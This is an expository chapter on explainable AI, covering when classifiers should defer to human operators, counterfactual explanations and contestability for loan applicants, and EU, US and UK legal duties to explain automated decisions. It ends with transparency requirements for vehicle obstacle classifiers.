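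**Passing uncertain cases to people.** The classifier can label the objects it classifies with high confidence and leave the rest to the operator. Suppose it passes on 20 of the 100 objects in the invented example, including six of its ten errors. It gets 76 of the remaining 80 right. If the operator gets 17 of the 20 right without seeing a label, the total is 93, better than either result in the earlier table. But she has to judge all 20 herself, and nobody checks the other four errors. The classifier would have gotten 14 of the 20 right, so the arrangement improves accuracy only if she gets more than 14 right.

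The difficulty is knowing when the classifier is unsure. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, propose a rule for neural networks that give each category a probability:

1. For each category, average the probabilities over all the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Among the examples that it wrongly put in that category, find the one whose probabilities are closest to this average.
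3. Use that distance as a limit. If a new object is at least that far from the average, pass it to a person.

A single unusual error close to the average makes the limit very strict, so the operator has to review many correct labels. Sikar and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits and small photographs, without human reviewers. No rule of this kind catches errors the classifier makes with full confidence. The obstacle tree, for example, gives no measure of doubt, so it would never refer the woman with the bicycle to the operator.

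Telling operators the correct answer after each case could teach them when to distrust the classifier, but someone must establish that answer soon afterwards. This is easy in a simulator and often impossible at work. Warning operators that the AI can make mistakes is much easier. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Researchers should check that warned operators don't also start rejecting good advice.

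Operators can also learn faulty reasoning from an AI's explanations. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people paired some of the AI's correct advice with incorrect explanations. These explanations reduced people's performance while they had the AI's help and left them with faulty reasoning when they later did the task alone. A test that scores only the final labels would count such advice as correct, so developers who use explanations to train operators also need to test how well those operators perform without them.

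## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An operator sees a classifier's label in time to override it, but the person affected by the decision usually learns of it afterwards and can't see the classifier. Whether an explanation helps her depends on what she wants to do about the decision.

### What affected people ask for

*A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) reports a survey of 62 members of the public, 98.4% of whom thought that a bank owes customers an explanation when it refuses them a loan. Most wanted the full list of criteria (83.3%) and the bank's concerns about the application (81.7%). Fewer (43.3%) wanted to know what role AI had played. In a separate survey of 37 bank employees, 86.5% supported a mandatory right to an explanation. Both samples were small, and the public respondents were recruited through emails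 and social media advertisements, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 58 people what they would challenge about a fictional refusal of a home loan. Twenty-eight would challenge the factors behind the decision or the weight each one had. Ten objected to the use of AI, which they thought could not take individual circumstances into account. When the researchers offered five kinds of explanation, 43% preferred one that gave each factor's effect and the changes that would have led to approval. Only 16% preferred the changes alone.

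The researchers then ran an experiment with 267 people, who read that a bank had refused Kim a loan. Everyone saw what information the bank had requested. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked uncertain decisions, and whether Kim could appeal. Participants rated the bank's information as much fairer when it included an explanation, and they rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could appeal. The researchers found no evidence that the employee's checks made a difference. Even when Kim could appeal, participants could still rate Kim's influence on the outcome as low. The ratings are opinions about how a fictional person was treated, and an explanation could raise them without helping anyone find a mistake.

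People who imagine that a decision is about them ask for help as well as information. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 21 people who rented out their homes read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of illegal holiday letting, threatened a penalty of up to 21,750 euros, and mentioned an AI system. The system was modelled on one proposed for Amsterdam. The participants wanted to know who was responsible, discuss the decision with officials and outside advisers, and get support in challenging it, including from others in the same position.

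In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people question a researcher before deciding whether to adopt an employment-prediction algorithm or a health wristband for older people. Those who considered the system risky asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Participants gained confidence from the answers but had trouble judging how well they understood the system.

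In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts standard explanations of a credit decision, and nine of the experts completed a questionnaire. Despite their legal training, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

Some people affected by a decision want the decision-maker to consider their circumstances, some want to correct a mistake, and others want to plan for next time.

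### Two true answers to one applicant

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain a decision without opening up the model. The explanation describes an altered applicant who would have received a different decision, usually the one who differs least:

x′ = the closest point to x for which d(x′) ≠ d(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's feature values and d for the decision. A contrastive explanation names the features that would have to change, and a counterfactual also gives their new values.

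An invented bank uses this rule and approves a loan if the score is at least 4:

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the bank refuses. Either of these changes would have led to approval:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of 35,000 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| No missed payment | 6 − 0 = 6 |

Both answers are true, but the applicant hears the "closest" one, which depends on how much income the bank chooses to treat as equal to one missed payment. If it chooses 10,000, the change in income has a distance of 0.5 and is closer. If it chooses 1,000, that distance is 5 and the missed payment is closer.

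### Recourse and contestation

Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error. An applicant who hears only about her income may spend a year looking for a better-paid job, even though with a correct record she would have qualified on an income of 20,000. If she had heard about the missed payment, she would have noticed the error at once, because she knows she never missed one.

If she did miss the payment, the income figure becomes the more useful answer, because it helps her plan and she can't undo the missed payment.

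The income figure therefore offers recourse, while the missed payment gives grounds to contest the decision. Huang and Grote argue that a single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes. Recourse requires features people can change, while discrimination claims usually concern features they can't, such as race or age.

Recourse is cooperative, since the bank and the applicant both gain if she becomes a better borrower, but contestation is adversarial, because the bank may lose money or trust if she finds a mistake. The bank could therefore choose the counterfactual that reveals least, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

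For clerical errors, Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct, which is simpler than any explanation. A counterfactual explanation reveals an error only if it happens to mention the wrong entry.

Counterfactuals have limits as advice too. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Huang and Grote discuss, point out that a counterfactual describes a better position without showing how to reach it, and often leaves out links between features. For example, an applicant might reach 35,000 by changing jobs, but a lender that also counts years with the same employer could then give her a lower score.

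### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove the decision wrong

Now suppose that the record is correct and the applicant still believes the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish four things that she might show, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Level | What the applicant shows |
|---|---|
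| Normatively contestable | The decision doesn't fit the facts, since she would repay the loan |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision doesn't fit what her true feature values justify, given the risk the bank accepts |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision about some applicant very similar to her |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model gives a wrong probability for some applicant very similar to her |

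All four levels use the bank's own standards. If a bank lends only to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying, it knowingly turns away some who would have repaid. If it refuses an applicant whose true chance was 30% but who would have repaid, that applicant has a complaint at the top level but not at the level below it.

Legal scholars have suggested that explanations support contestation by exposing conflicts with common sense. An applicant might learn, for instance, that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on a model simple enough to check by hand. Each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and her true chance of repaying is equal to x. The bank should approve applicants from 0.5 upwards. Its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x from there on, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.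 Cases like theirs show what can follow:

| Applicant | Explanation | Common sense | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.20, refused | Counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | Similar people should get the same decision | The model wrongly approves at 0.26 |
| x = 0.60, approved | LIME: a higher x lowers the estimate | A higher x should help | The estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.6 |
| x = 0.55, approved | Anchor: approval for everyone from just above 0.25 to 0.75 | People below 0.5 should not get loans | The model wrongly approves at 0.49 |

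In each case, common sense is right and the model is faulty, but the decision about the applicant is correct. If the first applicant complained that someone almost identical got a loan, the right response would be to refuse that person too.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, conflicts of these kinds guarantee an error nearby. One condition is that the common-sense rule applies, and it may not. For example, a lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old who is otherwise the same. Most models also make some errors near any given person, so finding one is only weak evidence that the decision about her was wrong. It could justify reviewing the decision, though not overturning it.

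### Evidence that could overturn it

Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that gives a bank reason, by its own standards, to change its decision. One kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank's training process could have produced any of 100 such models, and 40 of them would approve the applicant. Either those 40 or the other 60 are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. The bank would have to draw the models without regard to her features, because otherwise it could pick ones that agree.

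Disagreement among the models is a strong reason to review the decision, but it seems too weak to justify reversing it automatically, since most of the models also produce a refusal. Even if all the models agreed, the decision could still be wrong, because they may all have been trained on the same misleading data.

Proof that a feature value is wrong is more decisive. If the applicant proves that she missed no payment, the bank's rule gives her a score of 6, and the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its rule. To use this kind of evidence with a model more complicated than the loan rule, she needs to see her record and rerun the model with corrected values.

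The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can give the professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts to consider. The loan applicant might likewise show that her payment was late because the bank's website had failed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence, and they prove that an ideal classifier does at least as well on average when it has more. This is harder to apply to one person, because the bank's model has no weight for a website failure and somebody has to judge how much it matters. Applicants will also submit only the evidence that favours them, a case the proof does not cover.

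### Counterfactuals with support

Huang and Grote give counterfactuals a larger role, partly because they set a lower standard, on which information supports contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is about the candidate's own rejection, not an error in a nearby case. It gives him grounds for a challenge even if the employer can find a counterfactual with a smaller change.

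The main example is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. A discrimination lawsuit followed, on the ground that the employers' algorithm relied on personality tests irrelevant to the work. The useful counterfactual for Behm is that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness lowered the result but did not affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs as evidence about his work. Another candidate could receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports.

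Finding the right counterfactual among all the true ones is difficult. Changing only a candidate's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would have got her an interview. Two features give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people test a limited number of their own what-if questions on the model. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private data.

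People may not know which questions to ask, so Huang and Grote would also provide case workers with legal, statistical and practical knowledge. This fits what readers of the letter about holiday lets asked for. *Contestability on the Margins*, which concerns public services, also calls for more resources for the intermediaries who help applicants. It suggests a system could ask for more information when a case is close to the threshold, as the loan applicant's is.

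The two proposals have much in common. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to see their records and ask the model what-if questions, but they reject a ready-made explanation as a substitute for this. No trial has yet tested whether either proposal helps people overturn more wrong decisions.

### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

All of this costs money, and a bank may prefer not to provide it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations, which she bases on their interest in informed self-advocacy. This covers both finding a way through an institution's rules and challenging its decisions. One way to set out the argument is:

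1. People have a strong interest in planning their lives around the rules that institutions apply to them, and in challenging wrong decisions.
2. They can't do this without knowing how an institution reached its decision.
3. The interest is important enough to outweigh the cost of telling them.
4. Institutions that make important decisions about people therefore owe them an explanation.

Huang and Grote report that critics have attacked each premise. Some doubt that an interest in self-advocacy can support a right by itself, and look for a deeper or additional basis. Finding one would change the basis of the right but not necessarily remove the right.

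A more practical objection is that explanations don't give people the knowledge they need. Taylor argues that explanations can miss the factors that made the difference, and Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret them. Counterfactuals are easier to understand, and case workers could help people with what they still don't understand. But the clerical error suggests that this objection also takes too narrow a view of what people need to know, because the applicant needs her record more than an account of how the model works.

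Critics object that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than anyone applies to human institutions. They add that knowing the rules could help people game them, especially people who are already well off. They propose studying the effects of algorithms on society instead, or having independent bodies test models as they test medicines. Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives give the individual no way to act on her own behalf.

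Independent testing would not find an error in one applicant's file, but she could find it in minutes if the bank showed her the file. The moral case is strongest for giving applicants information that is easy to provide and that only they can check, and for letting them present facts the model left out, as they could to a human loan officer. It is weaker for giving them a detailed account of the model, which is harder to produce and few could use without help.

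### A person hit by a vehicle

The obstacle tree's only counterfactual for the woman with the bicycle is that it would have labelled her a "person" if she had been near a crosswalk. This is true but useless as advice, because the fault was the classifier's rather than hers. Unlike the loan applicant, she never asked for a decision and may not have known that a classifier was making one.

The same sentence is useful as evidence of a fault. A loan applicant may never be able to prove that she would have repaid, but nobody disputes that the woman is a person, so we can tell without an explanation that the woman's label is wrong at the highest of the four levels. The counterfactual also shows that her location alone made the difference, and location should not decide whether someone counts as a person.

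The other kinds of evidence help locate the fault. Her feature values were correct, so the sensors did not cause the error. The equally accurate tree that does not use the crosswalk would have labelled her as a person. If the vehicle's cameras also recorded her legs moving, the classifier did not use evidence that could have corrected the label.

A successful challenge has to lead to a remedy such as compensation or a repair to the classifier, because changing the label afterwards can't undo an injury. The injured person or her family would also have trouble bringing a challenge alone. They would need access to the classifier and the recorded feature values, both held by the company that built the vehicle, and someone to run the what-if test for them.

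## Meeting the legal duty to explain

Whether or not people have a moral right to an explanation, several laws already give them a legal one. These are the main ones in the European Union (EU), the United States and the United Kingdom:

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | An organisation that makes an important decision by computer alone | How it used the person's data to reach the result | May 2018 |
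| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | A lender that uses automated processing to assess a consumer | The assessment, and how the processing affected the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
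| US Regulation B | A lender that refuses credit | The specific principal reasons | 1970s |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | An organisation that makes an important decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | February 2026 |

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions about a person that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Anyone subject to one can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which is not binding.

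They also disputed who makes the decision when a credit agency calculates a score and a bank uses it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the ruling as saying that a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain a score without knowing how the agency calculated it, and the agency would owe no explanation.

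### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency later told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

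An Austrian court decided in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information, but the agency sent her nothing further. The court responsible for enforcing that decision appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

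The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This has several consequences:

- The explanation must describe the calculation that produced the result. If the profile that cost her the contract differed from the "equal weighting" one, the agency has to explain the difference.
- She must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used.
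- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.
- A complicated model does not excuse the agency from explaining it.

The court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view and contest the decision. It also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

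The word "actually" legally requires the explanation to be faithful to the model, and the requirement to be concise rules out printing the whole model. A small decision tree can easily meet both requirements, because a sufficient reason for its decision is exact and usually short. An organisation that uses an opaque model has to find a short explanation that is still true, and it bears the risk of failing. This is a legal reason to prefer readable models, in addition to the practical ones.

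### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing anything more. The CJEU ruled that an organisation that relies on trade secrets, or on the privacy of other people in its data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges held that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance like this.

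The compromise protects the formula, but it may leave CK unable to check the explanation herself. Someone with technical skill at the authority or court has to compare the explanation with the model. CK has a separate right to see her own data and verify that they are correct. This right can be more useful, as the clerical error in the earlier loan example showed.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low.

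The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about such decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Explaining the decisions better would have addressed only the lack of information. Uber had already received a separate fine of 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

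Uber has appealed, so the fine is not final. Uber told Reuters (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority had calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

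If an employee had genuinely reviewed each deactivation in this case, Article 22 would not have applied, and drivers would not have had the right to an explanation that comes with it. But people often accept a classifier's wrong labels, so an explanation is still needed when a human reviews the decision.

### Loans and high-risk systems

The EU's new consumer credit directive applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Because this is a directive, she relies on the national law that puts it into effect.

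The legal scholar Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, objects that the directive leaves "logic", "significance" and "effects" undefined. He recommends interpreting these terms with the help of the GDPR, which uses similar words. If courts do so, the requirements of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would probably apply to lenders.

Article 86 of the AI Act, whose current text is available from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers more kinds of decision. A person can demand an explanation from an organisation that based a decision on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a job applicant could demand an explanation if a manager rejected her after reading an AI system's ranking.

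The right has several limits:

- It covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, whose areas include education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration.
- It leaves out point 2 of that list, which covers safety components of road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- National or EU law can make further exceptions.
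- It applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right.

Górski concludes from the last limit that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans but too broad as a general rule. A self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a work van is not a consumer under the credit directive. If the lender's employee makes the decision using a score, the GDPR right may not apply either, and Article 86 could then apply.

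### When Article 86 starts

Sources disagree about the start date. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026. Others report 2 December 2027, the EU's postponed date for many of the rules for Annex III systems.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the date on which Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act apply. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But under the same regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly from then on. That includes every high-risk system in use today, so probably nobody can rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027.

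Even then, it will not cover older systems as long as their design does not change, and suppliers can go on selling new copies of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits claimant may therefore have to wait until then for an explanation of a decision based on an old system, unless the GDPR already entitles her to one.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

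American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning was common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. It also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

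In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published guidance on complex models. The bureau said a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complicated to explain, and cannot pick the nearest reason from a standard checklist if that reason is inaccurate. The guidance is only the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau can withdraw it. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models.

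The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban on automated decisions in most cases. An organisation that makes such a decision must give the person information about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

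Unlike American lenders, British lenders have no general duty to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. But if a lender refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency, it must tell the applicant so and identify the agency.

### One refusal under different laws

The invented bank from the previous section refused an applicant a loan because she scored 3 points and it requires 4. She received 6 points for her income of 30,000 and lost 3 for a missed payment. The table shows whether various explanations of this refusal would probably satisfy each law, based on interpretations of the legal texts, not court rulings.

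| What the bank tells her | GDPR and credit directive | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her score was too low | No | No | No |
| The average weight of each factor for all applicants | No | No | No |
| An income of 35,000 would have been enough | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| An income of 35,000, or no missed payment, would have been enough | Yes | Yes, if it also explains the system's role | Yes, if it states both as reasons |
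| The bank refuses anyone who earns less than 35,000 and has missed a payment | Yes | Yes, if it also explains the system's role | Yes |
| Raw SHAP scores | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only after translation into reasons |

The single counterfactual is true, but it omits the missed payment, so it does not identify all the data the bank used and may leave out a principal reason. The rule about people who earn less than 35,000 is a general form of a sufficient reason. It includes both her income and the missed payment, and it shows how much more income she would have needed.

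Sending only the formula would normally fail the European requirements, but this formula is so short that the bank could probably meet them by explaining it in words with her figures. No technical method is enough by itself for Article 86, because the bank also has to tell her what the system and the staff each did. For example, it could say that the program calculated the score and an employee refused the loan because of it. The credit directive requires something similar, since it covers the effect of the processing on the decision.

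The American rules are unusually precise about how to choose the principal reasons from a scoring system. The commentary accepts a comparison of the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the bank has these figures:

| | Points for income | Points for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 6 | −3 |
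| Average of those who barely passed | 5.5 | −1.2 |
| Average of all applicants | 9 | −1 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 0.5 points ahead on income and 1.8 behind on missed payments, so the missed payment is the only reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 3 points behind on income and 2 behind on missed payments, so income is the main reason.

For this model, the comparison with all applicants gives exactly the scores that SHAP gives when it treats the features as independent. SHAP can therefore support the notice that American law requires, at least for a model that adds up points. But the law also lets a lender compare the applicant with people who barely passed, which puts different reasons first. An applicant whose missed payment was a clerical error would learn more from that second comparison.

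Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rank ten explanation methods for Article 86. They read the article as requiring explanations to be faithful, stable and short, and they rate each method on these properties from 1 to 5. SHAP scores highest overall, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors at 0.68.

The ranking depends on judgement rather than tests. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers revised all of them. They gave SHAP the top rating of 5 for including only features that influence the output, but the earlier example of the silent alarm shows that an irrelevant feature can have the highest score. If that rating were 1, Anchors would come first. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

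### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that explanation in the technical sense is the wrong thing to offer consumers. His argument has three main steps:

1. Developers designed methods such as SHAP and LIME for their own use. Lawyers who saw the output in experiments were unsure what to make of it, so ordinary borrowers are unlikely to do better.
2. How someone reaches a decision is different from how they justify it. Nobody asks which neurons fired while a judge was thinking. The judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them.
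3. A borrower can challenge an argument of this kind, so the right to an explanation should include a legal justification.

He compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in court. A Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot simply state that the expert decided the case, and a bank should not be able to say only that a scoring system made the decision.

The bank might justify its decision to the invented applicant by stating that she missed a payment in March, that the law allows it to consider this because it bears on her ability to repay, and that its lending policy therefore requires a higher income. She could dispute the date, the law or the policy. Writing a justification can also expose an unlawful factor. The credit directive limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, so a bank that scored applicants by their friends on social media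 would struggle to justify its decisions.

But a bank could write a convincing justification for a decision it made on other grounds, as in the earlier example of a refusal based on a postcode. Górski mentions a Wisconsin case in which the courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score because the decision had a separate rationale. That rationale either made the score unimportant or helped to conceal its influence, depending on how good the rationale was.

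His proposal is therefore convincing as an addition to a faithful explanation, but not as a replacement for one. He calls for both in his formal conclusion, although much of his argument is against the technical part. The CJEU requires an account of what the agency "actually applied", which a justification that ignores the model would not provide.

Groups that represent affected people want evidence as well as reasons. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, brought the drivers' complaint against Uber. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the drivers seek data about the decisions and is preparing a class action for compensation. To prove such a claim, drivers need records of what the system did to each of them, which a short explanation does not contain.

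Companies object that disclosure would reveal valuable methods and cost too much. European courts have been sympathetic to the concern about secrecy. According to Górski, before the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling they generally allowed companies to describe the categories of data and the main factors without publishing source code or exact parameters. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the factors' average weights across all cases. That now seems insufficient, because the CJEU's ruling entitles people to an explanation of their own result.

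The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because late technical standards threatened to make compliance much more expensive. Lenders can limit the cost by choosing a model from which a program can extract exact reasons. The cost is harder to avoid for a company that has already built its business on an opaque model.

### People harmed by a machine's mistake

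These laws were written for people whom organisations make decisions about, such as borrowers, workers and benefits claimants. They offer little to the woman with the bicycle. Regulation B and the credit directive cover only credit. Article 86 does not list a car's obstacle classifier among the systems it covers, and it expressly excludes safety components used to manage road traffic.

The GDPR is a doubtful basis too. An emergency braking system that does not respond to her certainly affects her, but it may never process data that identify her, and a court might not regard the label "other" as a decision about her under Article 22. Even if she could use the GDPR, she would have to ask for the explanation after the collision, and the company could give one only if it had kept the sensor data and the classifier's output.

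## Setting transparency requirements for safety-critical systems

Nobody can explain a collision from data that the vehicle never kept, so developers have to plan for explanations before a system enters use. The work goes in this order:

1. List the wrong labels that could kill someone, and how fast the system must respond in each case.
2. Choose categories according to the behaviour they call for.
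3. Decide what engineers must be able to explain before use, what the operator must see during use, and what the system must record for afterwards.
4. Put the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Which mistakes can kill

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avert the harm. The same questions work for wrong labels. For the obstacle classifier, the list might begin like this:

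| Object | Wrong label | Vehicle's response | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman pushing a bicycle | other | Keeps its speed | She dies |
| Cardboard box | person | Brakes hard | The car behind runs into it |
| Lamp post beside the road | person | Slows down | A short delay |

*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) points out that the direction of a classification error matters. Mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child, but an ordinary accuracy score counts both errors equally.

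The time available determines what kind of explanation is possible. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If someone steps out 30 metres ahead, the car has 16 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect her, classify her and start braking. No operator can read an explanation in that time. An object holding up traffic far ahead leaves time for more analysis, or for a person to look at it.

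For fast decisions, Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, recommend that the vehicle choose an action that is safe for every plausible category. In their example, a classifier gives a person walking a bicycle a 55% probability of being a cyclist, 40% of being a pedestrian and 5% of being a car. The most likely label, "cyclist", is wrong, but "cyclist" and "pedestrian" together have a 95% probability, so an action that is safe for both will be safe at least 95% of the time if the probabilities match real frequencies.

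A 5% risk is far too high when the result could be a death. If the developers demand 99% confidence, the vehicle must also allow for the object being a car, and the more categories it must allow for, the harder it is to find an action that suits them all. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that there may be no such action. This method doesn't work with the obstacle tree, which gives no probabilities.

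### Categories chosen by behaviour

Developers often take their categories from whatever dataset they train on. Mori and colleagues derive them from the law instead, using the German road traffic regulations as an example:

1. They list everything the law requires of a car, and the objects each rule mentions. The rule about letting pedestrians cross at a crossing, for instance, requires the car to yield to pedestrians and to detect the crossing and the carriageway.
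2. They pass the requirements for a general category on to its members, so that a bus inherits the rules about vehicles.
3. They merge objects that call for exactly the same behaviour.
4. They arrange the results in a tree, placing each set of requirements under a smaller set that it contains. Where several positions are possible, the official penalties for traffic offences decide.

Mori and colleagues derived 39 categories from one country's law. They added six for collision safety, which separate, for example, obstacles likely to injure someone from those that are not. They then added familiar names, since the law alone gives no reason to distinguish a tree from a wall. The most detailed driving dataset for object detection had 23 categories. They did not test whether their categories improve driving.

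Most confusions between the legal categories would lead the car to break a rule. Mori and colleagues found only two cases in which assigning an object to the neighbouring category would be an acceptable cautious guess. Developers therefore can't assume that every doubtful object has a safe default.

Under this approach, the obstacle classifier's "person" category has to include both a woman with a bicycle and a man in a wheelchair, even though their outlines differ. The "other" category is too broad because it covers both paper bags and concrete blocks, and a car can drive over only the bags.

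The approach also shows what is wrong with the crosswalk feature. Mori and colleagues leave out relations between objects, such as one being near another, when they define categories. Being near a crosswalk can affect who goes first, but it has no bearing on whether something is a person, yet the obstacle tree uses it to classify objects. Developers could prevent this by requiring that a change only in an object's distance from a crosswalk never change its label. A program can check this requirement and show, without a road test, that the tree fails it for the woman.

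### Before, during and after use

The most detailed guidance on who needs which explanation comes from aviation. In March 2024, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which distinguishes the explanations that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need from those that pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators need.

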